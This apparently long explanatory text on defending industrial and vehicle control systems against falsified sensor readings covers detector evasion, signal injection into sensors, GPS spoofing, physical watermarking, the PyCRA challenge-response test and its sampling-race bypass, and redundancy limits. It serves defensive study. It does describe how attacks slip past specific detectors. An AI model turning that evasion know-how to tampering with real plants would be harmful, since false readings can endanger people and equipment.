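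The adversary can also learn from recorded data. Ud din and colleagues trained a program to generate false vehicle readings using only recordings of normal driving, without giving it the vehicle's equations or any details of the detector. The program takes as input the past values of the readings it falsifies and the readings it can't change, and produces values that fit both. In a simulated electric car, its false readings made the car leave its lane by 2.51 m, about two thirds of the width of a typical motorway lane, while evading five intrusion detectors. In real-time tests with truck hardware connected to a simulator, they produced a speed error of about 8 km/h and stayed below the detection threshold.

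An attacker who doesn't know the model can therefore use recordings instead, as in a power grid, but ud din and colleagues still assume a good deal of access. The attacker must record a long stretch of normal driving unnoticed and be able to overwrite messages on a vehicle network that doesn't authenticate them. Driving conditions during the attack must also match those in the recordings. They claim the attack evades detectors that measure the size of the residuals. A detector that checks whether the residuals persistently lean in one direction might do better, as the signed running total does in the tank.

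Learned detectors also have trouble when nobody is trying to evade them. Lenz, Raab and colleagues at RWTH Aachen University tried to build one detector for both the physical process and the network of an industrial plant (*On the Challenges of Holistic Intrusion Detection in ICS*, 2026). One approach required sorting continuous readings, such as water levels, into a limited number of categories. The best way to do this depended on how the researchers scored the result. Sorting the readings into groups of equal size gave an accuracy of 77%, but the share of attack data that the detector flagged rounded to zero. A detector that never raised an alarm could also score well on accuracy, because it would be right whenever there was no attack.

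Help Net Security's *ICS intrusion detection has blind spots that complicate plant security* points out that plant operators buying a detector have no way to know which score the vendor optimized for.

The Aachen researchers also tried a detector based on a large language model, hoping to avoid setting many parameters by hand. On the full SWaT process, it needed more than the 96 gigabytes of graphics memory on their machine. When they applied it to one part of the process at a time, it raised alarms almost constantly, except in one part where the readings varied little. Such a detector treats almost every input as unsafe, so operators can't tell real attacks from false alarms.

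In their last test, Lenz and colleagues used a detector that learns the normal timing of network messages. On one simulated link, messages arrived about 46 milliseconds apart whether the connection was wired or wireless, but the standard deviation rose from 0.37 milliseconds on the wire to 1.47 milliseconds on a wireless channel with heavy disturbance. They warn that the detector can't tell a disturbed channel from an attack. If engineers widen its tolerance to match the disturbance, an attacker can delay messages by about four times as much without being noticed.

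## Signed readings that are false, and ways to test a sensor

Detectors judge readings by how plausible they look. A digital signature lets the monitor check something more definite, which is whether a message comes from the device named on it. This can suggest an argument:

1. The message "1.5 m" comes unaltered from the tank's gauge.
2. Nobody has tampered with the gauge.
3. Therefore the water is at 1.5 m.

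The conclusion follows only if we add that the gauge measured the water. Authenticity means that a message comes unaltered from its stated sender, so it concerns only what happened after the sender produced the number. If sludge seals the opening of the pressure sensor while the water is at 1.5 m, a gauge that nobody has tampered with can keep sending correctly signed readings of 1.5 m until the tank overflows.

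### What signatures and trusted hardware establish

A device signs a message by using a secret key to compute a short tag from the message's contents. The receiver checks that the tag matches the message. If anyone has changed a digit, the check fails, and an adversary without the key can't compute a new tag that would pass.

Suppose the tank's controller signs each level reading before sending it to the control centre:

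| What the adversary does | Whether the signature exposes it |
|---|---|
| Changes 2.5 m to 1.5 m in a computer that relays the message | Yes |
| Sends last night's signed readings again | Only if each message includes a time or a running number |
| Blocks the messages | No, though a gap in the running numbers shows that some are missing |
| Changes the range stored in the controller | No |
| Feeds 12 milliamperes into the wire from the gauge | No |
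| Interferes physically with the gauge | No |

The signature does not reveal the attacks in the last three rows because they change the number before the controller signs it. A gauge that signed its own readings would also defeat the false current in the wire, but not physical interference, because there is no message to sign until the gauge has converted the physical quantity into an electrical one. Giechaskiel and Rasmussen (2019) write in *Taxonomy and Challenges of Out-of-Band Signal Injection Attacks and Defenses* that this conversion "fundamentally cannot be authenticated".

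Trusted hardware protects a different part of the system. A trusted execution environment is a section of a processor that ordinary software on the same chip can't read or alter. *CyFence* (Longari, Pozone and colleagues, 2025) used one to guard a controller for anti-lock brakes. Three small programs run inside it. One receives the sensor values and stores the controller's settings, another checks whether the controller's commands fit a model of the physical system, and the last decides what to do if they don't. The control program stays outside because it is larger, is harder to verify and needs updates.

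This arrangement can catch an attacker who rewrites the control program, changes its target value or alters its commands. It can also catch an attacker who exploits a bug after the controller has started, which secure boot misses because it checks the software only at start-up.

*CyFence* treats data from external sensors as true. If a wheel sensor reports the wrong speed, the control program computes the right response to that speed, and the isolated checker approves it. The trusted hardware protects the decision procedure, but a trust-based attack doesn't tamper with that procedure.

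Much industrial equipment has neither protection, partly because old devices and protocols stay in use for so long. A utility that wants signed readings from 500 gauges also has to put a key in each one, keep the keys secret and replace them when a gauge fails. Speed is another obstacle because, as Longari and colleagues point out, a control loop has strict deadlines and any security check must finish within each cycle. Their checks added very little delay on a modern processor, which suggests that speed is less of a problem for new equipment than for old.

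### Interference before the reading becomes a number

Inside a sensor, a transducer turns a physical quantity into a weak electrical signal. An amplifier strengthens the signal, a filter removes noise and a converter samples the result at regular intervals to produce numbers. Yan, Shin and colleagues call this a "chain of blind trust" in *SoK*, because each component treats whatever it receives as valid. An attacker can introduce a false signal at any point before the conversion to numbers, sometimes using a form of energy the sensor was not meant to measure.

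An accelerometer, for example, contains a tiny weight on springs. Acceleration shifts the weight, and the sensor measures the shift electrically. Sound at the weight's natural frequency also shifts it, back and forth. The resulting signal should average to zero, and a good filter would remove it. If the filter lets some through, the converter that digitizes the signal can make it look like steady motion.

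Suppose the converter takes 1,000 samples a second and the weight vibrates 5,000 times a second. The weight completes exactly five vibrations between samples, so every sample measures it at the same position. The sensor then reports a constant acceleration even though it is stationary. Engineers call this effect aliasing.

Trippel, Weisse and colleagues used sound to make accelerometers output values the researchers chose. In one demonstration, the sensor's output spelled "WALNUT" when plotted. In another, they steered a remote-controlled car by playing sound at the motionless phone that controlled it.

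Keeping control of a sensor is harder than gaining it. If the converter in the example runs 0.02% fast, the constant acceleration becomes a swing back and forth once a second. *Injected and Delivered*, a later study that tested 25 devices, found that small drifts of this kind made the false readings fluctuate, and that few earlier attacks had effectively controlled sensors inside real systems. It describes how an attacker can regain control by adjusting the strength or the timing of the sound.

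Other experiments used light and ultrasound. Panoff, Dutta and colleagues, in *On Sensor Security in the Era of IoT and CPS*, collected these results:

| Sensor | Interference | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|
| Voice assistant's microphone | Laser whose brightness followed recorded speech | The device accepted commands from 110 m away, and from another building through the windows |
| Voice assistant's microphone | Speech carried on ultrasound that people can't hear | The device recognized over 80% of commands despite 75 decibels of background noise |
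| Lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses | Laser of the same wavelength | False walls appeared 40 to 70 m from the lidar |
| Lidar | Laser of the same wavelength | Up to 10 false points, or a blind area of up to 1 square metre |

The 110 m in the table is the attacker's distance from the microphone, while the 40 to 70 m is how far away the nonexistent walls appeared to be. None of these experiments shows how often an attack would succeed against a moving car or a device behind a curtain.

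Magnetic fields can affect electrical sensors in a similar way. In March 2026 pv magazine interviewed Mohammad Al Faruque, a University of California professor who studies solar power plant inverters. An inverter converts the panels' current into the form the grid uses, and its controller relies on current and voltage sensors. His team hid about $45 worth of electronics in a coffee mug and used the magnetic field they produced to disturb nearby sensors of this kind. The team switched the field on remotely and adjusted its strength.

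Al Faruque knew of no reported attack of this kind on a solar plant. The interview also gives no figures for the distance or the size of the error, so it is good evidence that the sensors are vulnerable but little evidence of what an attacker could do to a plant's output. He recommends inspecting plants for objects left behind and keeping strangers away from the inverters. His team is also developing sensors that resist magnetic interference, but these cost more, and he doubts that the industry will pay for them until there is an incident.

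The remedy depends on where the deception takes place. Yan and colleagues exclude from their study an attacker who warms a temperature sensor with a hairdryer. As with the candle and the thermostat, the sensor correctly measures the air around it, so the remedy has to come from the rest of the system. A manufacturer can reduce interference with the sensor's own workings. An accelerometer can have a better filter, a soundproof box or a microphone beside it to detect the resonant tone. Converters can also sample at slightly irregular intervals, which disrupts the exact timing that aliasing needs.

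Shielding doesn't suit every sensor. A box that blocks an attacker's laser from reaching a lidar would also block the reflections of the lidar's own laser.

### Satellite navigation

Satellite navigation is the clearest case of attacks happening outside the laboratory. A GPS receiver picks up signals from several satellites at once. Each signal includes the time it was sent, and the receiver calculates its distance from each satellite using the time the signal took to arrive. Radio waves travel 300 m in a microsecond, so a timing error of one microsecond changes the calculated distance by 300 m. The signals are extremely weak when they reach the ground, and a nearby transmitter can drown them out.

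A jammer blocks the signals, whereas a spoofer replaces them with false ones that lead the receiver to a wrong position or time. Panoff and colleagues note that a powerful transmission isn't enough for spoofing, because the attacker also has to choose a false location and calculate when each satellite's signal would arrive there. They also report that spoofing and jamming are believed to have caused several ship collisions, but this claim doesn't establish the cause or separate the two attacks. When a receiver loses its signal, the crew can turn to radar and the view from the bridge, but they have no obvious reason to do so when the chart shows a false position.

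Signing the satellites' messages would stop an attacker from forging them, but a receiver could still calculate a false position. Suppose an attacker puts an antenna at a harbour entrance, picks up the signals of all the satellites there and retransmits them more strongly to a ship 1 km away. The messages are authentic, but the extra journey delays all the signals equally, by about 3.3 microseconds. The receiver treats a shared delay as an error in its own clock, so it shows the ship at the harbour entrance.

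The receiver could detect an apparent jump in its clock, if the clock is accurate enough to make a jump of a few microseconds suspicious. It could also compare its position with other evidence of the ship's movement, such as speed and compass heading. An attacker who introduces the false signals slowly causes less of a jump to detect, as in the slow attack on the tank.

Some systems use satellite signals only for the time. Phasor measurement units, which compare voltage angles at distant points on a power grid, need clocks that agree closely. On a 60-hertz grid, one cycle lasts 16.7 milliseconds, so a 1-millisecond clock error shifts the measured angle by 21.6 degrees. The unit measures and reports the voltage correctly, but the report it signs has the wrong time. Panoff and colleagues warn that even small timing errors could cause a wrong response, such as shutting down a generator.

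Aircraft also use radio guidance from the ground, such as the instrument landing system, which guides them down to the runway. Panoff and colleagues report that Sathaye and colleagues attacked the system's receivers and produced position errors of 50 m.

### A secret signal in the commands

A monitor that can't authenticate the physical measurement itself can still test whether the readings respond to something the adversary didn't expect. Mo and Sinopoli devised one such test, physical watermarking, to detect replayed readings. The controller adds a small secret random signal to its commands and checks whether the readings show the signal's effect.

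*An On-line Design of Physical Watermarks* (2018) writes the system's response as

xₖ₊₁ = Axₖ + Bφₖ + wₖ

Here xₖ is the state of the plant at step k, and A describes how it carries over to the next step. φₖ is the secret signal, B describes how strongly it affects the plant, and wₖ is the ordinary random disturbance. In a plant with a working controller, the secret signal comes on top of the normal command:

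uₖ = uₖ* + φₖ

where uₖ* is the command the controller would have given anyway.

Without a watermark, replay works because a steady plant behaves much the same from one night to the next. The recorded readings may at first differ from the monitor's state estimate. *Physical Watermarking for Replay Attack Detection in Continuous-time Systems* (2021) explains that in some systems this difference grows until the detector raises an alarm. Other systems need a watermark because the monitor keeps correcting its estimate with the false readings, so the difference fades and the detector soon raises alarms no more often than it would in a healthy plant.

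Suppose the water tank's controller tosses a secret coin every minute. On heads it lets in 10 litres more than it otherwise would, and on tails 10 litres less, which raises or lowers the level by 1 mm. If an adversary replays last night's readings, they reflect last night's coin tosses, which match tonight's about half the time. In the other minutes, the reading is wrong by 2 mm.

With the same noise as before, a standard deviation of 0.5 mm, and an alarm threshold of 1.5 mm, the size of the secret change determines how fast the monitor detects the replay:

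| Secret change each minute | Relative cost | Chance of an alarm in any minute | Time for a 99% chance of an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.27%, all false alarms | Not applicable |
| 2.5 litres | 1 | 1.3% | About 6 hours |
| 5 litres | 4 | 8.1% | About 55 minutes |
| 10 litres | 16 | 42% | About 9 minutes |

A detector that accumulates evidence would be faster, especially with the small changes.

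The cost column follows the linear quadratic Gaussian (LQG) cost, the usual measure of control performance. It averages the squared deviations from the target and the squared size of the commands, each with a weight the operator chooses. Doubling the size of the secret signal therefore quadruples the added cost. The normal command was already the best by this measure, so any watermark makes control worse. *An Online Approach to Physical Watermark Design* (2019) treats watermark design as an optimization problem that weighs this loss against the gain in detection.

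The loss hardly matters for the tank. Ten litres is less than 1% of the 1,200 that arrive each minute, and the level varies by only a few millimetres. The same relative disturbance could spoil the product in a process with tight tolerances, and valves that move every minute wear out sooner. The plant also has to accept these effects all year, even though an attack may never come.

For linear systems, designers can calculate exactly how much a watermark degrades control and how it affects detection. *A Nonlinear Incremental Approach for Replay Attack Detection* (2026) extends watermarking to nonlinear plants, using measures of how strongly a difference in a system's input can change its output. The operator can add this watermark without redesigning the controller or detector.

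The watermark fails against an adversary who can read the commands and has a model of the plant. In a covert attack, the adversary subtracts only its own effect from the true readings, so the readings still contain the response to the secret signal. The adversary can also fabricate readings entirely by feeding the observed commands into its model and reporting the output. Encrypting the commands helps only if the adversary isn't inside the controller or the pump's electronics, where the commands have to be readable.

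A slow attack doesn't even require reading the commands. If the adversary takes the gauge's live readings and subtracts a little more each minute, the altered readings still contain all the 1 mm steps from the coin tosses. The watermark doesn't expose this attack because it detects only readings that have stopped responding to changes in the plant.

*Algorithmic detection of false data injection attacks in cyber-physical systems* (Das, Ghosh and Chatterjee, 2025) makes a related criticism of a watermark-based detector that others had proved optimal. The proof assumes bell-curve noise and one kind of attack. The paper's own detector needs neither assumption and performed about as well in experiments. It allows for an adversary who knows the plant's equations and the detection method. But the guarantee that it will rarely miss an attack applies only when the interference exceeds a certain size,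 so an adversary who interferes only slightly over a long time could still escape detection.

### A sensor that falls silent

An active sensor, such as a radar or an ultrasonic rangefinder, can run a test without disturbing the plant. It normally sends out energy and measures what comes back. If it stops sending and still receives a signal, that signal must have another source.

Shoukry and colleagues introduced this test in 2015 under the name PyCRA, for physical challenge-response authentication. Shoukry, Martin and colleagues (2016), in *Attack Resilience and Recovery using Physical Challenge Response Authentication for Active Sensors*, give a fuller account. The sensor normally emits a signal A(t). PyCRA multiplies it by a random switch:

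B(t) = u(t)A(t), where u(t) is 0 or 1

When u is 0, the sensor emits nothing, checks its receiver, and declares an attack if a signal is present. It can resume measuring within milliseconds.

An attacker who notices the silence will also try to stop transmitting, but no transmitter stops instantly. In one of the researchers' examples, the attacker switches off as soon as the sensor does, and the false signal takes 2 milliseconds to die away. The sensor's own signal takes 15 times as long and could otherwise hide the attacker's. PyCRA therefore uses a model of the sensor to predict how its own signal should fade, subtracts that prediction from what it receives, and detects the attack in what remains.

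The test can sometimes recover the true reading as well. A magnetic sensor on a car's wheel measures speed by the frequency at which the teeth of a metal ring pass it. If the sensor receives signals at 50 and 120 hertz, the frequencies alone don't show which signal comes from the wheel. During a silence, the wheel's signal fades as the model predicts and the attacker's doesn't, so the sensor can discard the false one. In a simulation that Shoukry and colleagues describe, a false reading from one wheel sensor made a car braking on ice skid off the road.

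The protection also assumes that the attacker has no access to the sensor's hardware or software, and that the object being measured is genuine. If someone holds a board in front of an ultrasonic level gauge, the false reading will pass the test, because the echo from the board stops when the gauge stops emitting. Passive sensors such as thermometers and microphones have no emission to switch off, so they can't use PyCRA.

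In *Sampling Race*, Shin, Son and colleagues (2016) found a more basic weakness in PyCRA. It relies on the attacker's delay in stopping the false signal, but a digital sensor samples its receiver only at intervals. If the attacker can stop between two samples, the sensor never records the lingering signal.

*Sampling Race* demonstrated a complete bypass of PyCRA on a medical drop counter, using a cheap microcontroller and a few simple components. The counter uses an infrared beam to count the drops in an infusion, so a false count could lead to the wrong dose. According to a summary from KAIST, the researchers' university, the original PyCRA work sampled 200,000 times a second, or once every 5 microseconds, and the attacker could react in as little as 2.8 microseconds. Because the attacker can react between samples, no sample contains anything false, and the sensor's model of its own fading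 signal doesn't help.

Shoukry and colleagues were right that the attacker's delay can never be zero, but the sensor has to sample quickly enough to observe it. Catching this attacker would take more than about 357,000 samples a second, and the attacker could respond with faster components. The side with the faster electronics has the advantage, so cheap, small sensors will often fail to detect the attack.

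The 2016 version of PyCRA includes a "confusion phase", in which the sensor emits so weakly that an attacker has trouble noticing when it stops. This could slow the attacker's reaction. The phase appeared in May, before *Sampling Race* raised the objection in August. According to the KAIST summary, the attack defeats the confusion phase too if the attacker can detect the drop in the signal, but the phase is meant to make that drop hard to detect.

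Shin and colleagues concluded that no robust, general defence existed against spoofing of active sensors. Yan and colleagues, a group that includes Shin, later accepted that a more capable attacker may overcome PyCRA's random silences but said the scheme makes attacks much more difficult. The two conclusions are compatible because PyCRA stops attackers who transmit blindly or react slowly, though it doesn't provide the guarantee its designers hoped for.

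Lidars use randomness in a similar way. A lidar calculates distance from the time a laser pulse takes to return, so a false echo must arrive at the right moment to place an object where the attacker wants it. Modern lidars vary the timing of their pulses or give each pulse a recognizable pattern, called a fingerprint. According to *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026), manufacturers originally added these features to stop lidars from interfering with one another.

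An attacker can still flood the receiver with very frequent pulses. The same study describes the result as almost random noise, which would blind the lidar without creating a believable false picture. A more selective attack is worse because it could, for example, erase a pedestrian from the lidar's picture, as *A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit* (2026) describes. The paper also reports that attackers who adapt to timing fingerprints can still succeed. It proposes a chip that chooses new random parameters for every shot. The chip's designers assume that the attacker may know how the defence works but can't predict those parameters.

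### What a passed test shows, and for how long

A sensor that passes a random silence has shown only that its receiver contained no detectable foreign signal at the moments it looked. The attacker may begin a millisecond later. If silences come at random, on average once every T seconds, an attack that lasts d seconds falls entirely between them with probability

e^(−d/T)

Suppose a sensor goes silent about once a second. A false signal lasting a tenth of a second has a 90% chance of escaping detection, but one lasting five seconds has less than a 1% chance. The test is much better at protecting a tank, which takes minutes to overflow, than a brake, which can respond to a single bad reading. More frequent silences catch shorter attacks, but the sensor measures nothing while it is silent. One 5-millisecond silence every second takes up 0.5% of its working time, and 20 a second take up 10%.

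A watermark test needs many readings to produce a result, so the result always describes the recent past. In the tank with the 10-litre changes, nine minutes without an alarm are good evidence that the readings in those minutes weren't a replay, but they are no evidence about the tenth minute. The watermark signal also has to stay secret. If a plant reuses a short random sequence, an adversary with recordings could learn it.

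Even while a pass on the watermark test remains valid, it doesn't show that the reading is correct. A gauge that has always read 0.5 m too low passes every time, because its readings rise and fall by the right amount.

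## How many sensors can lie before the system is misled

A second and a third gauge on the water tank would expose one that always reads 0.5 m too low. With three gauges, the monitor can take the middle reading as the level. Suppose the true level is 2.50 m, one gauge falsely reads 1.50 m, and the others read 2.50 m and 2.49 m. The middle reading is 2.49 m. The average would be 2.16 m, and an adversary could move it further from the true level by making the false reading more extreme. A single false reading cannot move the middle value outside the range of the two accurate readings, but if two gauges falsely read 1.50 m, the middle reading is 1.50 m.

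The monitor can still detect the second attack, because readings of 1.50, 1.50 and 2.50 m differ by far more than ordinary error, but it can't tell which gauges are correct. Only an adversary who controls all three gauges can remove the disagreement. With three gauges, a monitor can therefore detect up to two false readings, but it can find the true level only if at most one is false. In general, a monitor needs s + 1 gauges to detect that s are false, and 2s + 1 to find the true level despite them.

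### Two explanations for the same readings

Most sensors in a plant measure different things, so the monitor can't simply take a vote. Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012), in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, studied the general case for linear systems:

x(t+1) = Ax(t)

y(t) = Cx(t) + a(t)

As in the watermarking equation, x is the state and A carries it over to the next step. C describes how the p sensors respond to the state. The adversary adds a(t) to the readings. The entries of a(t) are zero for honest sensors and can take any value for up to s false ones. The set of false sensors is fixed, on the assumption that breaking into a sensor takes much longer than calculating an estimate.

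Fawzi and colleagues showed that state recovery fails exactly when two different states could each have produced the same readings with at most s false sensors. Shoukry and Tabuada (2013), in *Event-Triggered State Observers for Sparse Sensor Noise/Attacks*, turned this into a condition on the plant's design. The monitor can always recover the state despite s false sensors if and only if, after any 2s sensors are removed, the rest still determine the state.

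Removing 2s sensors when only s are false seems excessive, and *Supervisory Control of Discrete-event Systems under Attacks* (2017) calls a similar result for systems described by sequences of events counter-intuitive. The reason is that the monitor has to compare two possible attacks, although only one has happened:

1. Suppose states x and x′ both fit the readings, each with at most s false sensors.
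2. At least p − 2s sensors are honest in both explanations.
3. Those sensors would therefore read the same in state x as in state x′.
4. If they determine the state, x and x′ must be the same state, so the readings have only one explanation.

Conversely, suppose that without some set of 2s sensors, the others can't distinguish x from x′. When the plant is in state x, the adversary can make half of the set give the readings they would give in x′, while the other half give the correct readings for x. The monitor can't tell which half is false, just as it couldn't with two gauges that read 1.50 and 2.50 m.

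To detect an attack, the monitor only has to rule out the possibility that every reading is true. If at most s of the p sensors give false readings, at least p − s readings are true. When any p − s sensors are enough to determine the state, the full set of readings can't match that of a healthy plant in a different state. Detection therefore requires that the state can still be determined after removing any s sensors, rather than any 2s.

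The three meters on the branching water main satisfy the condition for detecting one false meter, since any two of them determine both branch flows. But they don't satisfy the condition for recovery, because one meter can't determine two flows. This is why lowering the main reading by 3 left the same residuals as raising the north reading by 3. Adding a second meter to each branch, for five in all, would satisfy the recovery condition, because the operator could remove any two and the other three would still determine both flows. In this test, the operator never needs to remove meters that they have protected from tampering.

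A sensor's history can also make up for missing sensors. If an upper tank drains into a lower one, the speed at which the lower tank fills depends on the level in the upper tank. A monitor that knows the pipes and the lower tank's outflow can work out both levels from a gauge on the lower tank alone. With three such gauges, it could recover both levels even if one gauge gave false readings.

No design can tolerate false readings from half or more of its sensors. The sensors left after removing twice as many as are false must still be enough to determine the system's state, and if half are false, none are left. A monitor can therefore tolerate at most one false sensor out of three or four, and two out of five or six. *Secure Estimation based Kalman Filter for Cyber-Physical Systems against Adversarial Attacks* (2015) proves that, for suitable linear systems, this maximum stays the same even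 if the adversary switches to different sensors at every step.

### Plants that fall short of the condition

A plant that fails the 2s condition may still be safe to run. According to *Computationally Efficient Safe Control of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* (2025), if the plant's state can still be determined after any s sensors are removed, the monitor can narrow the state to a finite list of possibilities. With less redundancy, the list can be infinite.

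A short list of possible values can be enough to act on. Suppose two gauges read 1.50 m and 2.50 m, and one of them is false. An operator who sets the inflow equal to the outflow keeps the level steady, so the tank neither overflows nor runs dry, whichever gauge is right, as long as the flow meters are accurate.

*State Reconstruction Under Malicious Sensor Attacks* (2025) argues that an adversary would find it very hard to prevent recovery even in a plant that meets only the weaker condition. The error implied by the false readings would have to follow the plant's equations exactly from one step to the next. A random fault will hardly ever do that, but an adversary with a model of the plant can calculate such readings, as in a covert attack. This difficulty therefore protects better against faults and uninformed attackers than against well-prepared ones.

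*Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (2026), on automated control of mobile-phone networks, constructs an attack for any linear system that fails the 2s condition. In such a system, two states can differ in a way that changes the readings of at most 2s sensors, and because the system is linear, scaling up the difference doesn't affect the other sensors. An adversary who controls s sensors can therefore make a state far beyond the safe limit give the same readings as a safe state in which s other sensors are false. The proof shows only that the readings wouldn't reveal whether the plant was in the unsafe state, not that the adversary could bring it there.

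### Finding the honest sensors

Even when the readings have only one explanation, finding it can take a lot of computation. The direct method is to leave out s sensors at a time and test whether the remaining readings are consistent. *Secure Safety Filter* (2025), a study of flight control under sensor spoofing, tests every combination this way. Three sensors with one false give three combinations, and twenty with five false give 15,504. A hundred with ten false give about 17 trillion, which would take 200 days at a million tests per second.

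*Secure State Estimation For Cyber Physical Systems Under Sensor Attacks* (2014) uses a solver that combines logical search with arithmetic, and proves that its answer is correct. It takes less computation to find the state that minimizes the total size of the mismatches, called the ℓ₁ norm, than to count false sensors. For the gauges reading 1.50, 2.49 and 2.50 m, a level of 2.49 m gives mismatches of 0.99, 0 and 0.01 m, which total 1.00 m. Every other level gives a larger total, so the middle-value rule is the simplest case of this method.

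The shortcut doesn't always find the true state. It works if moving the estimate away from the true state would always worsen the total fit to the correct readings more than it could improve the fit to the false ones. With three identical gauges, two correct ones outweigh one false one. But a false sensor that is much more sensitive to the state than the others can outweigh several correct ones.

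In *Secure Data Reconstruction*, Yan, Markovsky and Lygeros (2025) use a recording of earlier readings and commands in place of equations for the plant. In a linear system, any weighted sum of stretches of genuine data is another stretch that the plant could have produced, and if the recording is varied enough, such sums can produce every possible stretch. The monitor searches for a sum that matches the new data on all but k channels.

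The doubling still applies, so the recording must describe the plant fully even after any 2k channels are removed, and channels here include commands as well as sensors. An operator who doesn't know k can start with a small number and raise it until a solution fits the data. The time needed for an exact search again grows exponentially with the size of the problem, and the researchers offer approximations like the one above. The recording must also be free of attacks, because the monitor has no other information about the plant.

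*Cyber Security of Sensor Systems for State Sequence Estimation* (2025) uses machine learning to discard falsified data before they reach an existing estimator. The method doesn't require the number of false sensors and allows the adversary to change which sensors are false at every step, but it also needs training data free of attacks. A method called "data-driven" may still need a model. Das and colleagues use the term for their detector, which requires the equations of the plant and its controller.

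Ballotta, Joseph and colleagues (2026), in *Sparsity in control problems*, describe the theory as well established for readings that a monitor can analyse after collecting a batch. They list noise, nonlinear plants and estimates updated with each new reading as open problems. An engineer can check by hand whether five meters on two pipes meet the 2s condition. Checking a large plant can take an impractical number of tests, so a utility with hundreds of sensors may not know how many false ones it can tolerate.

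### Controllers that must agree with one another

A monitor with three gauges can tolerate one false gauge, but three controllers that have to agree among themselves can't tolerate one false controller if their messages are unsigned. Lamport, Shostak and Pease described this in 1982 as the Byzantine generals problem. Generals around a city can communicate only by messenger, and some of them are traitors. The loyal generals must all follow the same order to attack or retreat, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the commander's order.

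In a system of three pump controllers, A gives orders to B and C. B receives "stop" from A, but C reports to B that A's order was "run". Either A sent two different orders or C is misreporting the one it received. B has to stop in case A is honest. But if A is dishonest and ordered C to run, C has to run for the same reason, and the two honest controllers do opposite things.

A fourth controller, D, solves the problem. If A tells B and D to stop and C to run, and all three pass on what they heard, each has two reports of "stop" and one of "run", so they follow the majority and stop. If D is the false one instead, B and C still each have two true reports and one false one. In general, a system needs at least 3f + 1 parties to tolerate f false ones.

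Signed messages remove this limit. B can show C the order that carries A's signature, and C can show B the contradictory one. Both then know that A is false and follow a default agreed in advance, such as stopping. This works for any number of false parties, though agreement is only meaningful if at least two honest parties remain. It requires signatures that nobody can forge and a known time limit for messages, so that honest parties notice when one is missing.

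| Task, with s false | Total required | If one is false |
|---|---|---|
| Detect that a gauge is false | s + 1 gauges | 2 |
| Find the true level | 2s + 1 gauges | 3 |
| Make honest controllers agree, unsigned messages | 3s + 1 controllers | 4 |
| Make honest controllers agree, signed messages | s + 2 controllers | 3 |

Signatures don't reduce the number of gauges needed. They help controllers catch a party that sends different messages to different recipients, but a false gauge can sign the same false reading and send it to everyone. *How Physicality Enables Trust* (Gil, Yemini and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes tasks in which machines pool what they have sensed from tasks in which they compute something together, such as a common speed. Success at the second kind of task doesn't guarantee success at the first. For example, four honest controllers can agree on a level of 1.50 m that came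 from one false gauge.

Many plants face both problems at once. Suppose two controllers each take the middle of the three gauge readings and stop their pumps at 2.50 m. The false gauge sends 1.50 m to one controller and 3.00 m to the other. Both controllers still get almost exactly the right water level, but the first gets 2.49 m and keeps pumping, while the second gets 2.50 m and stops.

### One cause, several false readings

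These guarantees all depend on knowing that at most s sensors give false readings. Ballotta and colleagues point out that without such a limit, neither more sensors nor a longer record helps, because any added reading may also be false. Engineers usually justify a small s by assuming that sensors fail independently.

The earlier figure of three days in a million on which two or more of three gauges fail is far too low if even a few failures are shared. If each gauge still fails on one day in a thousand, but one failure in twenty has a cause that makes all three fail, these shared failures add 50 days in a million.

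A common cause can enter at any point in the channels:

- One network or controller carries all the readings, so one break-in can change them all.
- One calibration procedure can give every gauge the same error, for instance if the technician's reference instrument is wrong. The attackers at Natanz probably falsified the calibration of a whole set of pressure sensors.
- One supplier may sell three gauges with the same flaw, or send all three the same malicious update.
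- One model may interpret every reading. If the liquid is a tenth lighter than water, three pressure gauges that assume water will all show 2.25 m when the level is 2.50 m.

*False process sensor data can be catastrophic but are not adequately addressed* (Control Global, 2024), by the control-system security specialist Joe Weiss, describes several cases, including the Taum Sauk reservoir in Missouri. In October 2005, staff there found that the conduit holding the level sensors was badly secured. The conduit moved and the sensors read too low, as any extra sensors in it would have. In December the pumps overfilled the reservoir until it collapsed.

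Three days before that collapse, petrol overflowed from a tank at the Buncefield depot in England. The tank had a gauge and an independent high-level switch as a backup. The gauge had stuck, and the switch never registered the rising petrol. The fire engulfed more than 20 tanks, and over 40 people were hurt. The case shows that separate hardware isn't enough to keep two instruments from both failing, though it isn't clear that the two failures had a common cause. Weiss mentions the design, installation and maintenance of the switch, and poor maintenance could have affected both instruments.

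A large number of sensors can make a false picture more convincing. On 24 February 2022, as Russia invaded Ukraine, 40 monitoring stations around Chernobyl reported a jump in radiation. The highest readings were 3 to 600 times the normal level. Early reports blamed radioactive dust stirred up by troops. According to Control Global, a later analysis, which drew partly on data from a second network, ruled that out with high confidence and suggested that somebody had manipulated the data. A majority vote among 40 independent stations can tolerate 19 false ones, but it fails if an adversary can alter all the readings where they are collected.

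### Monitoring the current in the wire

Weiss proposes measuring the raw electrical signals, such as the 4 to 20 milliamperes from the tank's gauge, and sending them over a network with no connection to the plant's control network. A separate computer would then compare these signals, which he calls "ground truth", with what the operators' screens show.

He describes a large factory that did this. The separate system found that more than half the sensors were out of calibration or not working, and that the feed pumps were performing poorly. The ordinary supervisory software had reported neither problem. The bad readings had a 3% effect on net productivity at a plant worth a billion dollars. The article doesn't name the factory. It also doesn't mention any attacker, so this is evidence that the method finds neglected faults, but not that it stops an adversary.

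The method would still expose much tampering. If an adversary changes the range stored in the controller or the value on the display, the current in the wire stays the same and no longer matches the reading. The method might even have exposed the overpressure attack at Natanz, where the falsification probably happened after the signals left the sensors.

But a current is also a reading, and it can be false. In Weiss's own example, more than half of the supposed ground truth came from faulty sensors. An adversary can also feed a false current into the wire before the point where the monitor measures it, or interfere with the sensor itself. Many modern transmitters are small computers that store their own range, and an adversary who changes that range also alters the current.

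An attacker can also target the separate monitor, since people have to install its software, update it and read its alerts. If engineers use the same laptop or passwords for both networks, an attacker who steals them may get into both. When the two systems disagree, the operator knows that at least one is wrong, but with only two reports there is no majority to show which. The separate monitor is still worthwhile if it forces the attacker to carry out a second break-in.

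### Testing whether channels are independent

Two channels are independent against a given adversary if breaking into one doesn't help the adversary falsify the other. Engineers can start by tracing each channel from the water to the stored value and listing everything it relies on, including power supplies, passwords, suppliers and the people who calibrate it. Anything that appears on two lists is a possible common cause.

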